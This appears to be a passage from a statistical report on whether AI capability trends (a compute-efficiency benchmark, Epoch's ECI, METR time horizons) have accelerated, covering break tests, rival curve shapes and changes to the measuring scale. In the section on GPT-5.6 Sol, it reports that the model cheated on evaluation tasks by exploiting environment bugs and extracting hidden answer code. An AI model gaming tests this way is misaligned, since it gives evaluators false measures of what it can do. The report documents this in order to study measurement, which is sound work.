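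A change of reference could create a false break, but neither change is close to December 2025. By the paper's rule, the switch from GPT-4 to the human experts falls in December 2024 and the switch to Opus 5 in June 2026.

### The break in the compute multiplier

Jaffe and Sherburn fitted trends to 17 models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5. They calculated a Chow F statistic at each of the 12 release dates with at least three models on each side. To account for testing many dates, they repeated the scan on 3,000 artificial series made by resampling the residuals from a single fitted line.

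The largest F was 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and the p-value was below 0.001. The data include six models from before the break and 11 from GPT-5.2 onwards. The compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months before the break and every 3.0 months after it, so the line became 4.7 times as steep. R² rose from 0.82 for the single line to 0.96 for the two lines.

The search makes no practical difference here. With normal errors, an F of 26.5 at a date named in advance would have a p-value of about 0.00003. Even after a crude correction for the search, multiplying by 12, the p-value would be about 0.0003 and the break would still be significant.

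The date of the break is less certain. Jaffe and Sherburn resampled the tasks and runs 1,000 times and repeated the scan each time. The break fell at GPT-5.2 in 48% of the samples and at GPT-5.4, three months later, in 20%. Most of the other samples put it at Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.5. When the scan chooses the date anew in each sample, the 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months. Fixing the date narrows it to 2.3 to 4.8 months. The interval for the doubling time before the break is 6.6 to 54 months, which doesn't overlap with either of these.

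These intervals leave out the scatter of models around the trend. A Student-t interval for that scatter alone, using the 11 published multipliers after the break, runs from 2.2 to 4.4 months. A full interval would combine both sources of error and be wider than an interval for either one alone.

Other choices matter little. The published trend includes models that didn't set records, such as GPT-5.4, which scored below GPT-5.2. Keeping only the record-setting models after the break gives a doubling time of 3.1 months. The slope before the break also depends little on the oldest models, unlike the ECI's. Leaving out GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which worked with simpler tools than the others, changes the earlier doubling time from 14.0 months to 12.8.

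Jaffe and Sherburn also ran many such checks. The median doubling time after the break stayed between 2.5 and 3.0 months in all of them, including one that forced the two lines to meet and one that compared every model directly with the experts. The break passed the 5% threshold in at least 91% of the draws in every check except the one that dropped the two newest models, where it passed in 82%.

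### The final scores from the same runs

For the final scores, by contrast, Jaffe and Sherburn found no significant break in the performance multiplier. They fitted one line to the whole period and reported a doubling time of 14.6 months, with an interval of 8.4 to 29.8 months. They concluded that this measure shows no acceleration. The table compares the two results. Entries with an asterisk are new calculations from the published multipliers and the models' release dates.

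| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time, single line | 6.3 months* | 14.6 months |
| R² of the single line | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Largest F, at GPT-5.2 | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value if the date had been named | 0.00003* | 0.008* |
| p-value allowing for the search | below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time before GPT-5.2 | 14.0 months | 28 months* |
| Doubling time from GPT-5.2 on | 3.0 months | 11 months* |

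The search for a break date changes the p-value much more for the final scores. A single Chow test at the date of the compute multiplier's break gives a p-value of 0.008, but scanning across possible break dates raises it to 0.12.

But a p-value of 0.12 is not evidence that the rate stayed the same. The largest F falls on the same date as for the compute multiplier, and separate lines fitted before and after it suggest that final scores grew about 2.6 times as fast afterwards. The difference in slope has a p-value of 0.07 before correcting for the search over break dates. With six models before the break, the test could easily miss a change of this size. The data are compatible with both constant growth and a substantial acceleration in final scores, but they show that any acceleration was smaller than the one in the compute multiplier.

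The gap arises because the relationship between the two measures changed. From GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, the performance multiplier rose from 0.22 to 0.70 and the compute multiplier from 0.03 to 0.28. From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the performance multiplier rose from 0.70 to 1.14 and the compute multiplier from 0.28 to 2.30. Each doubling of the performance multiplier corresponded to a roughly fourfold rise in the compute multiplier in the earlier period and a roughly twentyfold rise in the later one.

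Diminishing returns could produce this pattern. Suppose an expert scores 0.3 after one hour and 0.6 after two, but 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. To double its compute multiplier, a weak model has to raise its final score from 0.3 to 0.6, while a model close to the expert's level only has to go from 0.9 to 1.0. Steady progress in final scores would then look like accelerating growth in the compute multiplier as models approached the expert's level.

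The 3.0-month doubling time describes savings in compute, not how quickly the results themselves improve. That doesn't make the compute multiplier wrong. A laboratory benefits if it can reach the same result with half the computing time, and those savings may be what someone forecasting the speed of AI research cares about.

### How far the TasteVal result reaches

The speed-up is also specific to this kind of work. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the scan with ECI scores in place of release dates, and the compute multiplier again broke at GPT-5.2 (F = 14.5, p = 0.003). It doubled every 15.7 ECI points before the break and every 4.6 after it, so each ECI point came with a much larger gain in experimental efficiency. Faster general progress alone would not have changed that relation. The ECI trend itself has no change of comparable size around December 2025, since even the slope of its last six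 records is less than a quarter above the rate since September 2024.

Eight tasks are a small sample of AI research, and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude from one task to another. Jaffe and Sherburn say that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and that they trust the trend more than any single model's score. They keep the tasks secret so that future models can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from repeating the runs.

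All eight tasks come with a fast, clear score, which real research often lacks. On four tasks, the team hid the scoring method. Claude Opus 5's multiplier then fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one when the scoring method was visible and about nine times when it was hidden. These results give no sign that growth is slower on messier problems, but two models and four tasks are too few to settle the question.

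The benchmark also leaves out the choice of which problems to work on. An AI labeller reviewed 540 final submissions from the models and classed none as containing a newly invented component. The gains came from tuning, combining or modifying known methods.

The result shows a large and recent speed-up in compute efficiency on eight short, well-defined research tasks, measured over nine and a half months. Broader conclusions require further assumptions and are sensitive to them. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their rate of 4.6 ECI points per doubling into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts AI development, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend continues, carries over to large-scale research, and is matched by equally fast improvement in the unmeasured parts of research judgement.

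## Telling a change of slope from a jump or a curve

A test can show that a single straight line fits a series poorly without showing which shape fits it well. A steeper slope, a one-off jump and a gradual curve can all produce the same significant result, but they lead to different forecasts.

### The rival shapes

Six shapes are plausible for a capability series on a scale where steady progress is straight, such as the ECI or the log of the time horizon:

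| Shape | Formula for the score | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slope change | a + b·t + d·max(t − ψ, 0) | b before the date ψ, b + d after it |
| Level jump | a + b·t, plus J from date ψ on | b before and after |
| Jump and slope change | A separate line on each side of ψ | Changes at ψ, as does the level |
| Smooth upward curve | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by 2c every year |
| Finite-time divergence | a + b / (t₀ − t) | Grows without limit as t approaches t₀ |
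| Successive S-curves | Several terms of the form K·σ((t − m) / s) | Rises and falls with each new wave |

An S-curve climbs fastest at its midpoint and then levels off. If a new technology takes over as improvement in an old one slows, their overlapping S-curves can look like steady growth for years.

Most analyses test only one or two of these shapes. Epoch AI acknowledged that its method for detecting accelerations assumed a single breakpoint, although real accelerations might be more gradual.

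### Epoch's comparison of eight curves

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared the shapes by how well they forecast later scores, a test that doesn't automatically favor a curve with more parameters.

The report used four metrics:

- the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- a mathematics index, which combines results on MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and the MathArena collection
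- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code

Epoch fitted eight curves to each metric:

| Curve | Formula |
|---|---|
| Single line | a + b·t |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC |
| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² |
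| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) |
| Hyperbola | a + b / (t₀ − t) |

Since the METR scores were already logarithms, the exponential curve in this list means double-exponential growth in the horizon itself.

Epoch compared the curves using *expanding-window cross-validation*. It fitted each curve to the scores up to an early cutoff, measured the curve's errors on later scores, then moved the cutoff forward by one observation and repeated. The first cutoff was January 2024 for METR's horizons, June 2024 for the ECI, September 2024 for the mathematics index and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch measured errors over several periods but chose six months in advance as the main one, as a compromise between testing a real forecast and working with the short history available.

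The choice of data points could also affect the ranking, so Epoch prepared each metric in four ways. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two gave the record a value for every day, either by holding it flat between releases or by drawing a straight line between records. The straight-line version keeps a burst of releases from looking like faster progress.

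Finally, Epoch checked how easily the top-ranked curve could change by leaving out each observation in turn, or each block of 10% of the daily values, and ranking the curves again. It included in the set of best-performing fits any curve that beat the overall top-ranked curve in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

The reasoning split did best on the ECI, METR's horizons and the mathematics index. On these metrics, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so the evidence against a single line was much stronger than the evidence for any one replacement, and Epoch could not give a precise growth rate.

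All three metrics consist largely of programming and mathematics. These fields suit reinforcement learning, where a model practises on problems and gets rewards for solving them, because computers can check the answers. Epoch warned that progress may not have sped up on work that is harder to check.

A single line fit the WeirdML V2 data best. Models get five attempts to submit working code on this benchmark and can't use outside tools, and Epoch suggested that progress didn't speed up there because recent training hasn't focused on such restricted conditions. A simpler explanation is that there is too little data to detect a change, since only about a year of it predates reasoning models. With five models spread evenly over a year and the ECI's scatter of 1.16 points, the slope would have a margin of ±4.7 points a year, so even a doubling of the rate could be hard to detect.

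### Sorting models by type

Epoch AI's September 2026 rates, 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, come from fitting the same two lines to newer ECI scores. On 12 September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for the others. By June 2026 it was 18.2 points above an extension of the slower line. The initial jump accounts for 4.7 points of that gap and the steeper slope for 13.5.

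The slope of the slower line again depends heavily on GPT-4. A new fit without GPT-4 gives a very different ratio:

| | With GPT-4 | Without GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope, non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 10.8 |
| Slope, reasoning models | 14.2 | 14.2 |
| Slope ratio | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Jump on 12 September 2024 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

The jump hardly changes, but most of the difference in slope disappears. The remaining difference of 3.4 points a year would still be statistically significant if the models' errors were independent. Even so, the claim of "more than twice as fast" depends on whether the flat year after GPT-4 belongs in the baseline.

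Another problem is that analysts settled on sorting models by type after seeing which models had done well, rather than naming a cause in advance. They could also have sorted them by tool use, developer or computing power spent on each answer. Choosing the best of several groupings is a search, just like choosing the best of several dates.

Cross-validation doesn't solve this, because the person who chose the categories could already see the later scores that it holds out of the fit. No reasoning model had come out by June 2024, the first cutoff for the ECI, so nobody could have fitted the second line then.

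The reasoning-model label also partly reflects release date, because Epoch AI applies it to every model released after GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025. This includes OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model, but the error doesn't affect the trend because GPT-4.1 never set a record. Epoch also notes that developers made several related changes within a few months: they used more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning, and their models began to write out long chains of reasoning. Dividing models by this label can't show which change mattered most.

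The months from September 2024 to February 2025 offer better evidence, because developers released both reasoning and non-reasoning models during that period. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on DeepSeek-V3, which had come out 25 days earlier, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the ECI. But Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored only 1.0 point higher than the December version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. These pairs suggest that reasoning training caused a jump, but its size is uncertain, and they provide little evidence about later growth.

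### How a jump can look like an earlier bend

Epoch AI dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. Those models could still be the cause, because Epoch's two lines had to meet at the break. A fit with that restriction can make a jump look like a change of slope at an earlier date.

Consider an invented series with no noise. The score rises by 8 points a year for six quarters, jumps by 5 points between quarters 6 and 7, and then rises by 16 points a year:

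| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 100 | 102 | 104 | 106 | 108 | 110 | 118 | 122 | 126 | 130 | 134 | 138 |

Two separate lines fit these scores perfectly. The best continuous fit bends at quarter 5.1, about four months before the jump. It gives a later slope of 17.7 points a year instead of 16, because its second segment includes part of the jump.

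This happens because the two lines cross J / Δ before the jump, where J is the jump in level and Δ is the rise in slope. Here that is 5 / 8 of a year, or two and a half quarters, which puts the crossing at quarter 4. But the scores for quarters 5 and 6 are still on the slower line, so the fitted bend comes later, at quarter 5.1.

Epoch's September lines show how large the effect could be in real data. The jump between them is 4.7 points and their slopes differ by 7.8 points a year, so they cross 0.6 years before 12 September 2024, in early February 2024. A fit that forced such lines to meet could easily put the bend in spring 2024, even if nothing changed until September.

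A jump alone can produce a false change in slope. Suppose the invented series rose by 8 points a year throughout, apart from the 5-point jump. The best continuous fit would then show growth speeding up from 8 to 11 points a year at quarter 3.6. A slowdown from 11 to 8 at quarter 9.4 would fit equally well.

Fitting both a bend and a jump to the same records is a useful check. For the 18 ECI records from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the best continuous fit bends no later than 29 February 2024 and leaves squared residuals totalling 30.9. Only GPT-4 comes before the bend, so the bend's exact date is arbitrary. Two separate lines, with the switch between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, leave only 19.3. If the September date of that switch counts as named in advance, both models have four parameters, so the jump describes these records better.

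A LessWrong discussion of METR's horizons refitted the bend repeatedly, each time leaving out a random 20% of the models. Half of the resulting dates fell between late February and early May 2024, and 95% came before mid-May, so a bend in September looked very unlikely. But resampling measures only how much the date varies when the same shape is fitted each time. If that shape is wrong, every fit can give nearly the same wrong date.

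The participants considered several causes. Training on human ratings began too early to explain the change, because OpenAI had used it since 2022, and reasoning models came too late. Some suggested that developers had begun to use reinforcement learning on checkable problems before they released reasoning models, and pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at programming in June 2024. Another participant proposed fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The author tried this and took the result as good evidence that reasoning was the cause, but accepted that reinforcement learning might have spread at the same time.

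The jump could explain the early date, but it doesn't rule out a change in early 2024. Non-reasoning models gained 10.8 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus onwards, after almost no gain in the previous year. Progress may have picked up that spring and then jumped in September.

### The case for successive S-curves

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that a plateau is as plausible as continued exponential growth. The paper fits a single S-curve to METR's time horizons, measured in minutes, for 15 record-setting models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint is 6 June 2025, which would mean the fastest gains had already passed.

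Their main model has two components:

horizon = γ₁ · base · (1 + γ₂ · reasoning)

The base component represents gains from larger models, better data and ordinary training. The reasoning component is zero for models without reasoning training. Each component follows its own S-curve, and their product can keep growing quickly when one flattens if the other is still rising. The estimated midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. After the second midpoint, growth would slow unless developers found another breakthrough of similar size.

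The argument relies on the fact that technologies tend to improve rapidly just after a new method arrives, and developers had been training models to reason for little more than a year. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints grows exponentially at first. Its growth rate then falls between the first and last midpoints as one component after another levels off, and the product itself levels off after the last midpoint. A rise in the growth rate therefore requires a new component, which in this case is reasoning.

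The reported fit is weak evidence for this model. The mean squared error, in squared minutes, was 27 for the single S-curve, 204 for the two-component model and 340 for METR's exponential. Measuring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest models, because a 15% error on a two-hour horizon is 18 minutes, while a 100% error on GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where equal percentage errors count equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason, that their model has more parameters, and that they tested every curve on the same data they had used to fit it.

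The growth rate of an S-curve in minutes is proportional to 1 − σ, so by the midpoint it has dropped to half its starting value. The single S-curve therefore implies that growth had slowed substantially by June 2025, but METR's horizons doubled faster after 2024 than over the whole series.

Results from later models are evidence against the single S-curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. GPT-5 came out two months after the estimated midpoint with a horizon of a little over two hours, and the curve's typical error was only five minutes, so the ceiling can't have been much above five hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was still compatible with that ceiling, at 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval from under two hours to over 20. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and Globaia gives METR's figure for April 2026 as roughly 17. METR had changed its tasks in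 the meantime and considers values above 16 hours less reliable, but a ceiling near five hours is now hard to defend.

The two-component model is harder to test. Its projection stays close to METR's until about July 2026, so the long horizons of that spring don't count against it. The two forecasts diverge after that, but the best models have reached the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. The ECI has no such limit yet. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, led the index by November 2026, so progress had not stopped, though it may have slowed.

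### The case for faster-than-exponential growth

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its AI 2027 scenario, has given substantial weight to the opposite possibility, *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. In its original AI 2027 forecast, the group gave this a probability of about 45%, even without counting any speed-up from AI doing the research.

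The main argument that later doublings of task length are easier than earlier ones concerns very long tasks. If an AI system could reliably do any task that takes a professional ten years, it would be odd for it to need four more doublings, and years of further development, before it could do 160-year tasks. The skills needed to plan, check and correct work over ten years should carry over to longer projects.

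The early forecast made each doubling 10% shorter than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, an unlimited number of doublings then takes

T · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10·T

If the first doubling took four months, the horizon would become infinite after 40 months. Growth would at first differ little from an ordinary exponential. After one year the horizon would be about 10 times its starting length, compared with 8 times under exponential growth. After two years it would be about 415 times its starting length, compared with 64 times.

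Critics objected to this model's behaviour and found errors in its code. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* reports that correcting the errors moved one median forecast for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original model and forecast full automation of coding about three to five years later. Much of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

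The argument about ten-year tasks implies that doublings must eventually become easier, but not that this has already begun at horizons of a few hours, so it could be right without helping to explain current data. The ECI data can't show whether it has begun either. In a quadratic fitted to the 13 records since September 2024, the annual growth rate rises by 2.6 points each year, with a 95% interval from −2.9 to 8.1. By Naam's rule of five points per doubling, the 10% assumption implies that the annual rate rises by five to six points in the first year. The interval includes both that rise and zero, which would mean a constant rate.

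METR's finding that the rate of progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled is evidence of faster growth at one company. But a one-time change of slope would produce the same ratio, so the finding would support superexponential growth only if the rate kept rising.

### Forecasts from the same data

The four shapes that Moss fitted to METR's newer data matched it about equally well, but their forecasts were years apart:

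| Trend in ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss also tried a curve that diverges at a finite date. The fitted date was almost the same as Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained practically no information about it. These results come mostly from models since 2024. When Moss added older models, the series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve could follow well.

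The same exercise works for the ECI. These four curves are new fits to the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. The hyperbola is set to diverge on 1 January 2030. The S-curve has a width s of 0.8 years and a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which Ge and colleagues estimated from METR's data. These values are illustrative and were not estimated from the ECI.

| Shape | Squared residuals | June 2027 | June 2028 |
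|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 20.4 | 168 | 171 |
| Straight line | 14.7 | 176 | 190 |
| Quadratic | 13.2 | 180 | 201 |
| Hyperbola | 15.2 | 193 | 259 |

The line, the quadratic and the hyperbola fit almost equally well. The S-curve fits somewhat worse, but a wider one with a later midpoint would fit better and level off later. The highest and lowest forecasts are 24 points apart after one year, roughly the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 88 points apart after two years.

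The hyperbola will be much easier to tell from the straight line than the quadratic will. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval of 166 to 176 for a record-setting model on 1 January 2027 if the straight line continues. The quadratic is only four points above the line in June 2027, so one new record could easily fit both. The hyperbola is 16 points above the line by then, well beyond the expected scatter.

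## Checking that the measuring scale did not change

A trend line can also bend because the meaning of the scores changed partway through the series. Maintainers of a measure add tasks, switch software and correct statistical mistakes, and they eventually run out of problems hard enough for the best models. Any of these can change the slope if it affects early and late models differently.

### A revised task suite

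METR's update of January 2026 is a well-documented example. It replaced the original suite, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 that had problems such as confusing instructions or faulty scoring, and revised another 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows:

| Start of window | TH1 | TH1.1 |
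|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 | 196.5 |
| 2023 | 165.3 | 130.8 |
| 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

METR's comparison gives horizons on both suites for seven models. The last column shows how much, in doublings a year, each revision steepens a line fitted to these seven models. That column and the other fits to selected models in this section are new calculations.

| Model | Release | TH1 (minutes) | TH1.1 (minutes) | Change | Effect on slope |
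|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% | +0.18 |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% | +0.22 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 | 60 | +7% | +0.00 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 | 121 | +29% | +0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 | 101 | +18% | +0.02 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 | 214 | +55% | +0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 320 | +11% | +0.02 |

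Lower scores at the start of a window and higher scores at the end both make the line steeper. The slope rises from 2.10 to 2.65 doublings a year, which shortens the doubling time from 174 days to 138. Nearly three-quarters of the change comes from the two versions of GPT-4. METR's fits for the two suites used slightly different sets of models, but this comparison uses the same seven models for both and gives the same 21% drop in doubling time, so the revised scores are enough to explain the drop.

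METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its in-house software, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It attributes only a small share of the changes in horizons to this move, but small changes can still affect the slope. METR ran five models on the old tasks with both systems, and a line fitted to their horizons gives a doubling time of 122 days on Vivaria and 105 on Inspect. Most of the difference comes from GPT-4o, the earliest of the five, whose horizon fell from 9.2 minutes on Vivaria to 6.0 on Inspect. METR also ran three models on the new tasks with both systems, and each model's horizon was almost the same on both.

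### What the long series hides

The full series kept its doubling time of 196 days after the revision, partly because the three oldest models, which strongly affect the slope, kept their TH1 horizons. The unchanged doubling time therefore does not by itself show that the revision made no difference to the long-run trend.

The effect of the revision on a slope depends only on the release dates and the changes in the scores. The revised scores raise the slope by 0.55 doublings a year for the seven models above, but by only 0.05 when GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are added. With those models included, the average release date falls between the two versions of GPT-4, so lowering the earlier one's score steepens the line and lowering the later one's flattens it by about as much.

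A test for a change in slope is much more sensitive to the same revision. With two lines that meet on 1 January 2024, the revision lowers the earlier slope by 0.21 doublings a year and raises the later one by 0.73. This increases the estimated acceleration by 0.94 doublings a year, even though the AI models are the same. METR noticed a small sign of this effect when it reported that the combined series was slightly less straight than the old one.

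On TH1, the rate since 2024 was 1.8 times the full-series rate, and on TH1.1 it is 2.2 times. The larger bend may be right, since METR considers the new suite an improvement and the old one may have hidden some of the acceleration. But the three oldest models have no TH1.1 scores, so the size of the bend depends on joining two scales. The safer ratio to quote compares the rate since 2024 with the rate since 2023, which doesn't involve those three models. It is about 1.5 on both suites.

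METR changed its tasks again in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, the new version adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. An analyst who adds time horizons from the new version to the old series would introduce another change in measurement, this time at the recent end.

### Where the tasks run out

TH1.1 has no task longer than 30 hours. When a model succeeds on most of the suite, few tasks are left for estimating the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the success curve. This makes the newest models the hardest to measure, and they also have some of the largest effects on a trend fitted to a short time window.

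A mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026 had this kind of uneven effect. The software had included a *regularisation* penalty, a term that discourages large parameter values, which made every success curve too shallow. A strong model's curve starts high on the short tasks, so if it falls too slowly, it crosses 50% at too long a task. A weak model fails most of the suite, so a curve that is too shallow crosses 50% at too short a task. The penalty therefore raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which steepened the trend. METR reported later that month that the fix cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

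In the same analysis, METR tried other reasonable success curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive. In one check, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved, because removing the occasional failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

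Corrections can also add up. Leaving out the public tasks and adjusting for noise in the task lengths together lower the Opus 4.6 horizon to 5 hours 20 minutes, less than half the published value. METR found that the noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Opus 4.5, so correcting for it would flatten the end of the trend. Most of these alternative estimates fall within METR's published intervals, but those intervals are very wide. METR still considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty.

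The table shows how a 35% error would change the growth rate calculated from five models released since 2024: GPT-4o (5 minutes), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. All five have published TH1.1 horizons, and each has a longer horizon than the one before it. A line fitted to them gives a doubling time of 90 days, close to METR's 88.6. The table also shows the effect on ten models spaced evenly over the same 18 months, with a doubling time of 88.6 days.

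| Horizons cut by 35% | Five models | Ten evenly spaced models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 days | 89 days |
| The last one | 98 days | 93 days |
| The last two | 102 days | 97 days |
| All of them | 90 days | 89 days |

Adding Opus 4.6 to the five models gives a doubling time of 91 days with its published horizon and 102 days with the corrected horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. These changes are substantial, but growth is still fast. The doubling time for the original five models would rise to 131 days only if the published horizons for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 were both more than three times too long.

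In its January note on the method's limitations, METR argues that errors in task length shouldn't affect the doubling time much, because task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. This argument is stronger for the full series than for a recent window. A factor of 10,000 is about 13 doublings. If the error grew steadily with length and reached a factor of two for the longest tasks, 12 real doublings would look like 13, and growth would seem 8% too fast. GPT-4o and Opus 4.5 are only six doublings apart, so a factor-of-two error over that range would make five real doublings look like six, and growth would seem 20% too fast.

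The bias could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger professionals attempt the harder tasks. The times for those tasks would then be too short relative to the easy ones, and the trend would be too shallow. Testing this requires data on who attempted which task, which ErnestScribbler has asked METR to provide.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The scoring rules can matter even more than the statistical model. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden shortcuts. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. Its horizon depends on how the analyst counts those attempts. The last column shows the doubling time after adding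 Sol, dated 26 June 2026, to the five models above.

| Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval | Doubling time with Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 109 days |
| Attempt discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 83 days |
| Success | over 270 hours | – | under 71 days |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure. This puts Sol's time horizon slightly below the 12 hours of Opus 4.6, so Sol wouldn't enter a series of record-setting models. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for this model. METR doesn't regard any of the three values as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, so the highest value would misleadingly suggest acceleration.

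If models released at different times cheat at different rates, any fixed rule for scoring cheating could bend the trend. According to METR, prompts and the wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats. It's worth plotting the cheating rate against release date before attributing a bend to better models.

### Straight on one scale, bent on another

Even without errors or revisions, acceleration depends on the choice of scale. This invented model series improves steadily by one unit of log-odds a year on a fixed test:

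| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of success | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Success rate | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Time horizon (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |

The horizons are based on the assumption that each unit of log-odds adds one doubling up to eight minutes and two doublings above that. Progress is constant on the log-odds scale, but the success rate rises fastest around year 3 and more slowly after that. The horizon doubles once a year until year 3 and twice a year afterwards, so a test on its logarithm would show that the growth rate had doubled.

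Changing the unit or the zero point of a scale leaves the slope ratio the same, but stretching one part of the scale more than another changes it. An analyst can therefore speak of acceleration in ability itself only if equal steps on the scale always mean equal improvements, as equal steps in degrees mean equal changes in temperature. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this property.

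METR estimates a time horizon of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In minutes, this increase is larger than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it is only 1.3 doublings. Lewis suggests that the logarithm is closer to what people mean by ability, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty. This is a reason to prefer the logarithmic scale, but it doesn't guarantee that each doubling is an equal step in ability.

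The ECI has the same weakness. Its units depend on the S-shaped function that converts benchmark results into capability, and Lewis notes that a straight line with cut-off ends fits the results about as well. He thinks switching functions would mostly change the gaps between neighbouring models, not the broad trend. Still, METR's ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic, reported by The Indian Express, compares slopes on an index of this kind. TasteVal's two measures gave very different growth rates for the same runs, which shows how much a change of scale can matter.

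### A possible artefact in both measures

The ECI and METR's horizons both accelerate in 2024, but Lewis thinks this could come from a shared flaw in how they handle *discrimination*. Discrimination, the α in the ECI formula, measures how strongly a test result responds to a difference in ability. If newer or harder tests have higher discrimination and the statistical model doesn't fully allow for it, steady progress will appear to speed up when AI models reach those tests.

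Long tasks could have higher discrimination because they require many steps in a row. Suppose a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%. Its success rate on a task with 20 independent steps then rises from 12% to 36%. The log-odds increase by 0.75 for the single step and by 1.40 for the long task, so the same improvement appears almost twice as large on the long task.

Lewis finds that progress on METR's suite steepens at about the point where models finish the very short tasks (roughly the easiest quarter) and move on to longer ones. In the ECI, benchmarks released since 2024 have, on average, about 1.5 times the discrimination of older ones. Many of these newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are also good at.

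Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive. Newer benchmarks could have higher discrimination without distorting the ECI, because it estimates a separate discrimination parameter, α, for each benchmark. A benchmark may also appear to discriminate poorly because most of the models tested on it score near its floor or ceiling.

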